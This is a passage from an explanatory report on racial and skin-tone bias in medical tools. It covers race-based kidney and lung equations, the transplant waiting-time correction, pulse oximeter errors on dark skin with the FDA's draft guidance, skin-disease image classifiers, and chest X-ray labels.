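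The multiplier's effects began well before patients needed a transplant, because a higher eGFR can postpone a diagnosis or a referral to a specialist. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that removing the multiplier from the 2009 equation would raise the share of Black adults with an eGFR below 60 from 5.8% to 10.4%, or by about 981,000 people. Some of those people would have a measured GFR above 60, so the figure is not a count of missed diagnoses.

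### The 2021 equation and its errors

In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended removing race from the calculation. Some hospitals had already deleted the multiplier without changing the rest of the equation. CKD-EPI instead refitted the equation without race, using the same data as in 2009. It also produced a version that adds cystatin C, another substance the kidneys filter from the blood, whose level depends less on muscle and diet than creatinine's does.

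The developers compared the equations with direct measurements in 4,050 other people, of whom 14.3% were Black. The table gives the median error in each group, in GFR points.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
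| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |
| 2012, cystatin C only | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 |

The 2021 creatinine equation's errors differ more between Black patients and everyone else than those of the equation it replaced. Without race, the equation gives the same estimate to everyone with a given creatinine level, age and sex, and that estimate falls between the two groups' averages. Estimates therefore tend to be too low for Black patients and too high for everyone else. For most individuals, this difference is small compared with the equation's ordinary errors. All the creatinine equations came within 30% of the measured value for 85% to 90% of people in both groups.

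Hsu, Yang and colleagues, in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, also found that leaving out race made the creatinine estimate less accurate in 1,248 adults with kidney disease whose kidney function had been measured directly. Removing genetic ancestry from an estimate that included it also made it less accurate, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The result for race seems to conflict with the finding by Zelnick and colleagues, but Zelnick's group studied Black patients within a narrow range of poor kidney function, and an equation can overestimate kidney function in that range and be about right on average.

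The argument for the 2021 equation therefore depends on which errors do more harm. An estimate that is too high can delay a diagnosis and a transplant. One that is too low can lead to a needless diagnosis, or lead a doctor to withhold a drug because it is unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Black Americans develop kidney failure at more than three times the rate of White Americans, so delay is the greater danger for them as a group. The change has drawbacks for others, though. The equation's developers projected that it would add about 0.6 million Black adults to those classified as having chronic kidney disease and remove about 3.1 million other adults, some of whom do have it.

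Adding cystatin C avoids most of this trade-off. The equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C has almost no median error for Black patients and a gap of 3.0 points between the groups, slightly smaller than the old equation's gap with the multiplier. It is also more precise than an equation that uses only one of them. The main obstacle is that cystatin C tests are less common than creatinine tests, which are cheap and routine.

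The federation of European laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black patients, and recommends wider use of cystatin C, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. In American data, the 2009 equation without its multiplier underestimates Black patients' GFR by 7.1 points. That error may be smaller in Europe, because the equation with the multiplier substantially overestimated kidney function in two European groups with African ancestry.

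### Giving back waiting time

A new equation does not restore waiting time that a transplant candidate has already lost. OPTN banned race-based eGFR formulas in transplant listing on July 27, 2022. Its board voted on December 5, 2022, to correct the waiting times of people already on the list, and the policy took effect on January 5, 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* gives the same date. A Mass General Brigham press release, *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, incorrectly dates the announcement to December 2023, a year late.

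An early proposal, OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, would have let each hospital decide whether to participate. The final policy required every kidney transplant program to review its Black candidates by January 3, 2024. To correct a patient's waiting time, the program had to find an old test result that was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or lower without it. OPTN then moved the start of the waiting time back to the date of that test.

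Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They studied 181,314 adults actively waiting for a kidney, 31.1% of them Black, using transplant data from January 2022 to June 2025. They used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend in transplant rates before a policy begins and tests whether the rate jumps or changes direction afterward.

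By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received corrections, gaining a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). It then fell slowly, by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month, though The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes it as leveling off. The rate for other candidates fell at the same pace, so Black candidates kept their gain relative to everyone else.

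Without a randomized control group, the study cannot prove that the policy caused the rise, but two other results make that likely. First, the rise was in transplants from deceased donors, which waiting time helps people get, with no significant change in transplants from living donors. Second, an earlier analysis, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024), found a rise among Black candidates but not among non-Black candidates with similar characteristics and waiting times. It found no apparent difference between the groups in deaths on the waiting list.

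Kidneys are scarce, so moving one person up the list moves somebody else down. The evaluation found no significant change in the transplant rate for other candidates, and the total number of transplants was growing. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.8 per 1,000 listings to a rise of 0.7. If every additional transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for another candidate, the others' rate would have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The data are therefore evidence against a one-for-one loss but do not rule out a smaller one.

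Many Black candidates did not receive corrections. A University of Colorado researcher found that 32% of Black candidates' listings were corrected in the first year, according to CU Anschutz. Some of the other candidates had lost no time, because they learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed, but some had lost time and could not prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) reports on 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Only 109 received corrections, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records and nine had died.

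The rule therefore favors patients who had regular blood tests years ago, at clinics whose records still exist. Patients with the least access to care are the least likely to have such records. The policy also cannot help anyone who never got onto a transplant list, perhaps because a reassuring eGFR kept them from seeing a specialist.

### Race in lung-function tests

Lung-function tests have used race for much longer. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out. Software then compares the result with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex, height and, for decades, race. In *Breathing Race into the Machine* (2014), Lundy Braun traced the idea to the era of slavery. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Southern physician who defended slavery, claimed that Black people's lungs held about 20% less air and that forced labor was good for their health. Later researchers kept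 finding lower average volumes in Black people and often treated the difference as natural, although poverty, polluted air and childhood illness can also reduce lung function.

US software commonly lowered the expected value for Black patients by 10% to 15%. Suppose a man blows out 3.0 liters and the expected value for a White man of his age and height is 4.0 liters. He has reached 75% of the expected value, below the traditional cutoff of 80%, so his lungs count as impaired. If he is Black and the software lowers the expected value by 15%, to 3.4 liters, he has reached 88% and his lungs count as healthy.

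James Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Testing*, calculated what would happen if the United States switched from race-specific equations to a single equation for everyone. The switch would change whether about 12.5 million people are classified as having impaired breathing. Diagnoses of impairment without blocked airways would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans.

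A diagnosis can bring treatment and compensation, but it can also disqualify someone from a job such as firefighting or lead a surgeon to decide that an operation is too risky. So the change would help and hurt people in both groups. Diao and colleagues found that the two sets of equations predicted breathing symptoms, hospital use and death about equally well, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the race-specific ones.

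### The case for keeping race

The economist Charles Manski has argued that doctors should use any information that improves a prediction, including race. Suppose that among patients with identical test results, 8% of Black patients and 4% of White patients have a disease, and that screening is worthwhile when the risk is above 6%. If a quarter of the patients are Black, the average risk is 5%, so a tool that ignores race will not recommend screening for anyone. A tool that includes race will recommend it for the Black patients, who would benefit from it.

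The argument is general. Let x be a patient's other features, r the patient's race, and U(a) the benefit of a treatment choice a. Then, on average over patients with the same x,

E[ max over a of E(U(a) given x and r) ] ≥ max over a of E(U(a) given x).

A doctor who knows a patient's race can always ignore it, so knowing it cannot make the best available choice worse. This is true even if race is not biological. Race may predict disease only because it is associated with poverty, pollution or discrimination, but a patient at higher risk for those reasons still needs the test.

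There is evidence that omitting race can do this kind of harm. Sara Khor and colleagues (2023) built models to predict whether colorectal cancer would return in 4,230 patients. The model without race had a false-negative rate of 12.0% for Hispanic patients and 3.1% for non-Hispanic White patients. With race and ethnicity included, the rates were 9.2% and 7.9%. The gap nearly closed, but mostly because the model missed more recurrences among White patients. The confidence intervals for Hispanic patients were also wide.

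Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson (2024) found that a race correction can compensate for unequal medical records rather than for a biological difference. Family history is an important predictor of colorectal cancer, but it is less reliably documented for Black patients. "No family history" may mean that no relative had the disease, or that no relative was ever diagnosed. In data on 77,836 adults, family history predicted cancer better for White participants than for Black ones. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk, and adding race moved more of them into the high-risk group, where they might be offered screening. Obermeyer had also led the study of the care-management score, so he was not indifferent to biased software.

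Removing race from a formula can also reduce the care Black patients receive. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* describes an older heart-risk calculator that gave Black patients higher risk estimates than other patients with the same test results, which could lead doctors to prescribe more statins to Black patients. Whether the additional statins were good prevention or overtreatment depends on whether the higher estimates were correct.

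Manski's inequality holds only if the predictions are right, and the people who made the kidney and lung equations had weak grounds for applying them so widely. A multiplier estimated from 197 Americans in a diet trial can be wrong for a patient in Johannesburg or for an American with one Black parent. Adding race can also make predictions worse if the recorded outcome is biased, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed for extra features in general. This objection is weaker for the kidney equation, whose developers had direct measurements of GFR, than for a tool trained on past diagnoses or spending.

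The inequality also concerns the best choice for each patient separately. A transplant list ranks patients against one another, so a more accurate estimate for one patient doesn't settle who should come first. Lung equations that treat the average for Black people as normal may be accurate about that average while hiding the damage that poverty and pollution have done to their lungs.

Including race in risk predictions may matter less than either side supposes. *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions*, a 2025 study of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, found that predictions without race were substantially miscalibrated for racial and ethnic groups, but that adding race brought only a small overall benefit. At least 95% of people would get the same recommendation either way. The others have risks close to the threshold for screening, where its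 benefits and drawbacks are nearly equal. The calculation assumes that screening has the same drawbacks for everyone and that finding the disease helps everyone equally, so it may not apply to decisions such as those about transplants, where a few points can delay a patient by years.

The best reply to the case for keeping race is to measure the factors it stood in for. Testing cystatin C does this for the kidney equation and makes the multiplier hard to defend wherever the test is available. Better family histories would do the same for cancer risk, but many of those histories don't exist because nobody diagnosed the relatives. Until a substitute is available, dropping race from a cancer risk tool could leave Black patients with less screening, so the change should first be tested on actual outcomes.

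### How far removal has gone

More and more specialties and health care institutions are dropping race from their tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). In heart-risk prediction, for example, the PREVENT equations, which leave out race, became the standard in March 2026, a doctor writes in *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (Undark, 2026).

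Local coalitions have done much of the work of removing race from clinical tools. In the Philadelphia area, twelve health systems agreed to drop race from four tools, and 721 patients moved onto or up the kidney transplant list, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. Of these patients, 63 received a kidney in 2023. Besides the kidney function formula, Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) lists spirometry, a calculator for the chance of a vaginal birth after a cesarean, and guidelines on anemia in pregnancy.

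Progress on lung tests has been slower. A New York City coalition successfully pressed the American Thoracic Society to update its advice on race in spirometry, according to the NYC Health Department. But five of the eight New York institutions that chose to work on lung-function tests were still at the planning stage in 2024, the Digital Medicine Society reports.

No single organization can remove a formula everywhere. A specialty society may withdraw its support while the formula stays in a hospital's software, an insurer's rules or the answers of a chatbot trained on older textbooks. The California Health Care Foundation says race-based tools survive because responsibility for them is divided among clinicians, vendors, specialty societies and payers, and it wants a statewide body to coordinate their removal. The kidney multiplier was easier to remove than most because the Organ Procurement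 and Transplantation Network could ban it from every US transplant program at once.

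## Oximeters and skin-disease classifiers developed on mostly light skin

Unlike the kidney equations, which treated Black patients differently on purpose, a pulse oximeter has no term for race. But it tends to read too high on dark skin, so it can miss dangerously low blood oxygen. Software that classifies photographs of skin disease also tends to do worse on dark skin. Developers built both technologies using data mostly from light-skinned people, but adding data from more dark-skinned people helps the software much more than the oximeter.

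### How an oximeter reads oxygen through skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs more red light when it has no oxygen attached and more infrared light when it does. The device uses this difference to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. A laboratory can measure saturation directly in blood drawn from an artery, but the draw often hurts and the result shows the level at only one moment.

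Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb most of the light at a steady rate. Arteries swell with each heartbeat, so the device looks for the small part of the signal that pulses. For each color it divides the pulse by the steady baseline, and then it compares the two:

R = (red pulse ÷ red baseline) ÷ (infrared pulse ÷ infrared baseline).

A lower R means more oxygen. Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, derive the saturation from R as

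saturation = (D₁ − R·k·D₂) ÷ [(D₁ − O₁) + R·k·(O₂ − D₂)].

D is how strongly hemoglobin absorbs light without oxygen, and O is how strongly it absorbs light with oxygen, for red (1) and infrared (2). k compares how far infrared and red light travel through the finger. The device cannot measure this, so manufacturers rely on experiments. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff take arterial samples, and the manufacturer records which saturation goes with each value of R. The device stores the resulting curve as a table. Using the same table for everybody assumes that a given R means the same saturation in each person.

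Dividing by the baseline removes much of the effect of skin pigment. If melanin, the main pigment in skin, blocks half the red light, it halves both the pulse and the baseline. But melanin also changes how light scatters, which changes k. A red LED emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the red light that gets through dark skin has a slightly longer average wavelength. Oxygen-poor blood absorbs that light less, so the blood looks better oxygenated than it is.

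Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, tested live pigs that had both pigmented and unpigmented skin. The red signal responded less to changes in oxygen on the pigmented skin. Comparing patches on the same animal rules out differences in health or care, which complicate comparisons between groups of patients, but pig skin differs from the skin of a human fingertip.

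The same percentage error in R distorts the reading more when oxygen is low. Suppose, for illustration, that pigment makes R 10% lower than it was in the volunteers. With standard absorption values for hemoglobin and k set to 1, the formula gives a reading of 98.3% for a true saturation of 97%, 90.1% for 88%, and 78.1% for 75%. The sickest patients can therefore get the most misleading readings.

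### Low oxygen that the device missed

The first reports of this problem are nearly 40 years old, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. It got much more attention in 2020, when a University of Michigan team published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The team paired oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. For readings of 92% to 96%, which doctors usually find reassuring, the team counted how often the true saturation was below 88%. Doctors call this occult hypoxemia, or hidden low oxygen.

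At the university's hospital, 11.7% of reassuring oximeter readings in Black patients were wrong, compared with 3.6% in White patients. In intensive care units at 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. These percentages depend partly on how many patients in each group had low oxygen. But the oximeters were also worse at distinguishing low from adequate oxygen in Black patients, and a difference in how sick the groups were would not easily explain that.

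*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same pattern on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals. Readings were also less consistent in Black patients, so even when an arterial sample had just confirmed a reading, the next normal reading was less reliable for them than for White patients. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* reports that COVID-19 patients at a British hospital had similar oximeter readings across ethnic groups when they moved to intensive care, but the median saturation in their arterial samples was 94.4% in White patients, 93.0% in Black and mixed-ethnicity patients and 91.6% in Indian and Pakistani patients. One would expect this if staff had used the same cutoff on readings that were too high for some groups.

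All these studies used race or ethnicity in place of skin tone, because hospitals rarely measure or record skin tone itself. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, did measure it. They tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had supplied for home use during the pandemic, on 903 intensive-care patients. A handheld instrument recorded the lightness (L\*) and yellowness (b\*) of each patient's skin, and the researchers combined the two into the individual typology angle (ITA):

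ITA = arctan[(L\* − 50) ÷ b\*], in degrees.

Lighter skin has a higher angle. The researchers compared a typical dark-skinned patient, at −44°, with a typical light-skinned one, at 46°. Depending on the model, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for the dark-skinned patient.

This small difference had a large effect on who would have been told to get help. The home scheme advised people to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on dark skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin. On every model, this false-negative rate was at least 2.3 times as high on dark skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin, as expected when readings are too high.

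The choice of oximeter model also mattered a great deal. The best model on dark skin missed a smaller share of low saturations than the worst model on light skin. The patients were all on ventilators, so the exact rates may differ for people at home.

### From a wrong reading to late treatment

During the pandemic, doctors used oxygen saturation to decide who should get certain COVID-19 drugs. Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment*, studied patients at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system. Among the 1,216 with paired measurements, occult hypoxemia occurred at least once in 28.5% of Black, 29.8% of Hispanic, 30.2% of Asian and 17.2% of White patients.

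The researchers used these pairs to build a model that estimated true saturation, then applied it to other patients. They identified 1,903 people whose true saturation had probably fallen to 94% or lower before their oximeter showed it or anyone gave them oxygen. At any given time, staff were 29% less likely to recognize eligibility for treatment in Black patients in this group than in White patients, and 23% less likely in Hispanic patients. When staff did recognize eligibility, the median delay was one hour longer for Black patients than for White patients. Staff never recognized the eligibility of 451 patients, 247 of them Black, which may matter more than an hour's delay.

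That study estimated the true saturation, so Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2023) followed it with *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, which used arterial samples from 186 hospitals. The odds that an oximeter missed a patient's need for treatment were 46% higher for Black patients than for White patients, and 18% higher for Hispanic patients. Patients whose need was missed got their drugs after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for those whose low oxygen the oximeter had detected. The patients whose need was missed also had 2.4 times the odds of returning to the hospital within 30 days, though the confidence interval was wide (1.4 to 4.2), and they were not significantly more likely to die.

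Patients of all races had similar delays and readmissions once the researchers accounted for the oximeter's error. Overestimates can therefore harm White patients too, but Black and Hispanic patients get them more often. The study could include only patients who had an arterial sample, so it left out people who didn't have one taken because their oximeter readings looked normal. Those patients may have done worse.

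The oximeters' measurement error is much better established than the size of the harm it causes. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) found that patients with hidden low oxygen went on to have more organ failure and more deaths in the hospital than similar patients without it. But hidden low oxygen may partly be a sign of other problems, such as poor circulation, which also disturbs the reading. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but that there was not enough evidence for firm conclusions about how much it contributes to differences in their health.

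### Scores and models that use the reading

Oximeter readings also go into other tools. Putcha and colleagues cite the Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index, which estimates how dangerous a blood clot in the lungs is. Researchers validated it with arterial saturation, but common online calculators accept an oximeter reading instead. In the simplified version, a saturation below 90% adds one point, and a patient with no points counts as low-risk. A patient whose true saturation is 89% but whose oximeter shows 91% could therefore score zero, and the doctor might consider treating them at home. Medicare also accepts oximeter readings when deciding who qualifies for home oxygen.

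An oximeter reading of 93% means something different on dark skin than on light skin, and the HbA1c test for diabetes has a similar problem. If a predictive model uses the reading as a feature and most of its training data come from light-skinned patients, it will mostly learn what 93% means for them. Other features may correct some of the error. In the British study, Black and mixed-ethnicity patients were breathing 31 times a minute when they moved to intensive care, compared with 26 for White patients, so a model that also used breathing rates might identify them as sicker than their oximeter readings suggested.

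A developer could also use the reading as a label, by training a model to predict which patients' oximeters will show low oxygen, and the error would then be harder to notice. With the worst device in the English study, about 62 of every 100 truly low measurements on dark skin would be labeled "above 94%", compared with 27 on light skin. As with the care-management score, testing the model against its labels would show almost no problem. Only arterial samples would reveal the error, and doctors often take those because an oximeter reading has worried them.

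### What US regulators ask of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear an oximeter for medical use before a company can sell it. Its 2013 guidance recommended testing the device on at least ten volunteers, including at least two with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever was more. A Johns Hopkins team later searched the FDA's public clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, Sleep Review reports, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Some companies may have tested dark-skinned volunteers without mentioning it, but a hospital choosing an oximeter could not tell whether they had.

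The FDA published a much stricter draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, in January 2025. It recommends testing at least 150 healthy volunteers and collecting at least 3,000 oximeter readings, each paired with an arterial blood measurement. Staff would match each volunteer's forehead to the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, and at least a quarter of the volunteers should fall into each of three ranges of the scale. Staff would also measure individual typology angle (ITA), a numerical measure of skin color, on the forehead and the finger.

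The draft limits both the overall error and the difference in error between skin tones. When true saturation is above 85%, the average error should differ by less than 1.5 percentage points between any two of the three groups, and by less than 1.5 points for a 100-degree change in ITA. Between 70% and 85%, the limit is 3.5 points.

A separate limit on the gap is necessary because averaging errors across all volunteers can obscure it. Manufacturers report accuracy as the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, and the draft limits it to 3%. Suppose an oximeter's readings are, on average, correct for light-skinned volunteers and 1.5 points too high for dark-skinned ones, with random errors of 1.4 points in both groups. If half the volunteers belong to each group, the overall error is √[(1.4² + 1.4² + 1.5²) ÷ 2], or about 1.8%, well within the limit.

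Company announcements are hard to judge. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones, but that number alone does not show how much the error differs between groups. Medtronic has clearance for a processor it designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

Even the draft's 1.5-point limit on the gap between dark and light skin may be too loose. Among the models that Martin and colleagues tested, the smallest average difference was 0.6 points, yet every model missed at least 2.3 times as many low saturations on dark skin as on light skin. Their patients were much sicker than the FDA's volunteers would be, so the 0.6 points is not directly comparable to the FDA's limit. But bedside decisions depend on a threshold, and a limit on average error does not directly control how many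 patients fall on the wrong side of it.

The draft is not final. Even if finalized, its recommendations would not be binding, since companies may propose other ways to show that a device is safe and effective. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed oximeters only among topics "under construction", below both of the agency's priority lists. In October 2026, the agency made finalizing the guidance a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA expects that some oximeters already on the market could meet the new criteria without major changes, which suggests that cost is not the only obstacle.

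### Who is in the skin photographs

Developers train skin-disease classifiers on photographs labeled with a diagnosis. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (David Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes 21 open collections with 106,950 images. Only 2,436 of the images had a recorded skin type. Of those, ten showed brown skin and one showed dark brown or black skin.

Some of this imbalance exists because skin cancer is much more common in light-skinned people. But the cancers that dark-skinned people get can look different or appear in different places. Melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer, more often develops on their palms or soles or under their nails. Inflammation that looks pink on light skin can look purple or gray-brown on dark skin. A model trained on few pictures of these signs has little chance to learn them.

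Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues measured the consequences in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022). They assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs from Stanford clinics with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They matched patients with the darkest skin to patients with the lightest skin who were similar in age, sex and type of diagnosis, so a difference in results could not simply come from harder cases in one group.

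They then tested how well three existing classifiers separated malignant from benign conditions. All three did much worse than in their developers' own tests, and worse on dark skin than on light skin. The table gives false-negative rates for the two that detected a reasonable number of cancers in at least one group.

| Classifier | Cancers missed, lightest skin | Cancers missed, darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
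| ModelDerm | 59% | 88% |
| DeepDerm | 31% | 77% |

The third classifier, trained on the widely used public dataset HAM10000, caught very few cancers in either group at its usual threshold. Auditors who compared only the gap between groups would have rated it the fairest of the three.

When Daneshjou and colleagues trained the models further on some of the diverse photographs, the performance gap between light and dark skin closed. But the team tested the retrained models on other photographs from the same collection, so the result does not show how well they would work at another clinic with different cameras and patients.

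### Doctors and image generators

Most planned uses of these classifiers leave the diagnosis to a doctor. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Matthew Groh and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. The doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, first alone and then with an AI system's suggestion. Alone, dermatologists were right 38% of the time and primary-care doctors 19%. Both groups were 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin.

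The AI's suggestions raised the accuracy of both dermatologists and primary-care doctors by more than a third. The accuracy gap between light and dark skin did not grow significantly for dermatologists, but it widened by about 5 percentage points for primary-care doctors because they improved more on light skin.

The system was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, so biased suggestions do not explain the wider gap. Doctors may need some knowledge of a disease to recognize a good suggestion, and primary-care doctors may know less about how diseases look on dark skin. The doctors also had only a photograph and could not examine or question the patient. Still, the experiment shows that equal accuracy in the software does not guarantee equal benefit when people use it. The AI also improved diagnosis for dark-skinned patients, so withholding it would have narrowed the gap by making diagnosis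 worse for everyone.

Image generators could ease or worsen the shortage of pictures of dark skin. Lucie Joerg and colleagues (2025) asked four of them, including Midjourney and the one in ChatGPT-4o, for pictures of 20 common skin conditions. Only about 10% of the 4,000 results showed dark skin. Adobe's Firefly showed it most often, in 38% of its pictures, but those pictures were the least medically accurate. Across all four generators, reviewers could identify the intended condition in only about 15% of the pictures they rated. A student or developer who used such pictures without checking them would have learned the wrong signs of disease and seen few examples on dark skin. Companies have since released newer generators, which may do better.

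Ira Ktena and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2024 that synthetic images can make a skin-disease classifier both more accurate and fairer on photographs from new sources. They added the images to the classifier's training data, with extra ones for underrepresented groups. They had trained their image generator for this purpose on labeled clinical images, so the approach still needs some real pictures of every group.

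### Measuring skin tone

The Stanford photographs, like most skin datasets that record skin tone, are labeled with the Fitzpatrick scale. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in 1975 to choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disease, so he sorted people by how easily they burn and tan. The original version had four types, all for White patients, and he later added type V for brown skin and type VI for black skin.

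This history makes the Fitzpatrick scale a poor one for testing fairness. Two of its six types cover most of the world's darker skin, and researchers often combine those two to get enough images. A person's answers about sunburn may not match their skin color. When raters assign a type from a photograph instead, they often disagree, and lighting can make the same arm look like two different types. Martin and colleagues argue that the scale and color charts both have major limitations for testing oximeters.

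The Monk scale has more dark shades but still relies on someone's judgment. ITA is measured with an instrument instead, and repeated measurements in the English study agreed closely. But the instrument has to be held against the skin, so nobody can reliably calculate ITA from an old clinic photograph. Skin tone also varies over the body, so the FDA wants it measured at the finger as well as the forehead.

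The usual ITA category for dark skin begins at −30°, so researchers could fill it with people just below that cutoff and learn little about the darkest skin. To prevent this, the FDA asks in its draft that at least half of the volunteers in the darkest group have an ITA of −50° or lower.

### When more data is enough

Adding dark-skinned volunteers can't by itself remove the gap in a two-color oximeter. Suppose that at a given R, dark-skinned people's true saturation is d points lower than light-skinned people's. The stored table can give only one reading for that R. If a share q of the volunteers have dark skin, the best average reading will be (1 − q)·d too high for dark-skinned people and q·d too low for light-skinned people. The gap between the two errors is

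(1 − q)·d + q·d = d,

whatever q is. If d is 1.5 points and 15% of the volunteers have dark skin, dark-skinned people's readings are about 1.3 points too high and light-skinned people's are 0.2 points too low. If half have dark skin, both errors are 0.75 points. This would still be an improvement, because readings that are too high are the more dangerous kind, but it is the same kind of compromise as the race-free creatinine equation.

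To shrink d itself, the device must either be less sensitive to pigment or measure it. Putcha and colleagues list proposals such as different colors of light, narrower bands of wavelengths and polarized light, but know of none that works consistently for every skin tone at every oxygen level. Correcting for the patient's recorded race would be a crude substitute, since skin tone varies widely within each racial group, as *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* points out.

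One manufacturer's results look more hopeful. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (Barker and Wilson, 2022) tested an oximeter that Masimo had calibrated on nearly equal numbers of dark- and light-skinned people. In 75 healthy volunteers, the average error was −0.20 points for Black people and −0.05 for White people. Balanced calibration cannot explain a gap that small, so if the result is right, the sensor or its signal processing must have made d small before calibration. However, both researchers worked for Masimo, and healthy volunteers have better circulation than many hospital patients.

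A skin-disease classifier has an advantage over an oximeter because a photograph shows skin tone along with the disease. The model can learn that the same disease looks different on different skin if it is trained on enough correctly labeled examples. That is probably why further training closed the gap at Stanford.

Correct labels are the harder part. Daneshjou and colleagues found that dermatologists, whose opinions serve as labels in many datasets, also did worse on dark skin. Mudassir, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness or Fallacy?* that doctors also tend to diagnose melanoma later in dark-skinned patients. More photographs would not fix this label bias. Biopsies avoid it, but doctors take them only when something looks suspicious, and rarely for a common rash.

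The number of ill people in a group also limits how well researchers can test a model. To estimate a false-negative rate of about 20% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, they need about 61 people with the disease (0.2 × 0.8 × 1.96² ÷ 0.1²). The Stanford collection has 207 photographs of the darkest skin, but only 48 show a cancer. Thousands more pictures of harmless moles on dark skin would make a dataset look more diverse but would not make that estimate more precise.

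## Chest X-ray classifiers that miss disease in underserved patients

A chest X-ray classifier estimates from the image how likely the patient is to have each of a dozen or so conditions, such as pneumonia, fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Developers usually take the labels from the radiologist's original report, because most chest X-rays have no equivalent of the biopsies that gave the Stanford skin photographs reliable labels. Hospitals could use the classifier to decide whose X-rays a doctor should look at first. If it reported a sick patient as healthy, that patient's X-ray would be among the last a doctor looked at.

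### Labels taken from reports

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained classifiers on three public collections containing 707,626 images in total: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At one minute per image, a radiologist working full time would need about six years to reread them all. The creators of the collections instead labeled the images with software that searches the original reports for mentions of disease.

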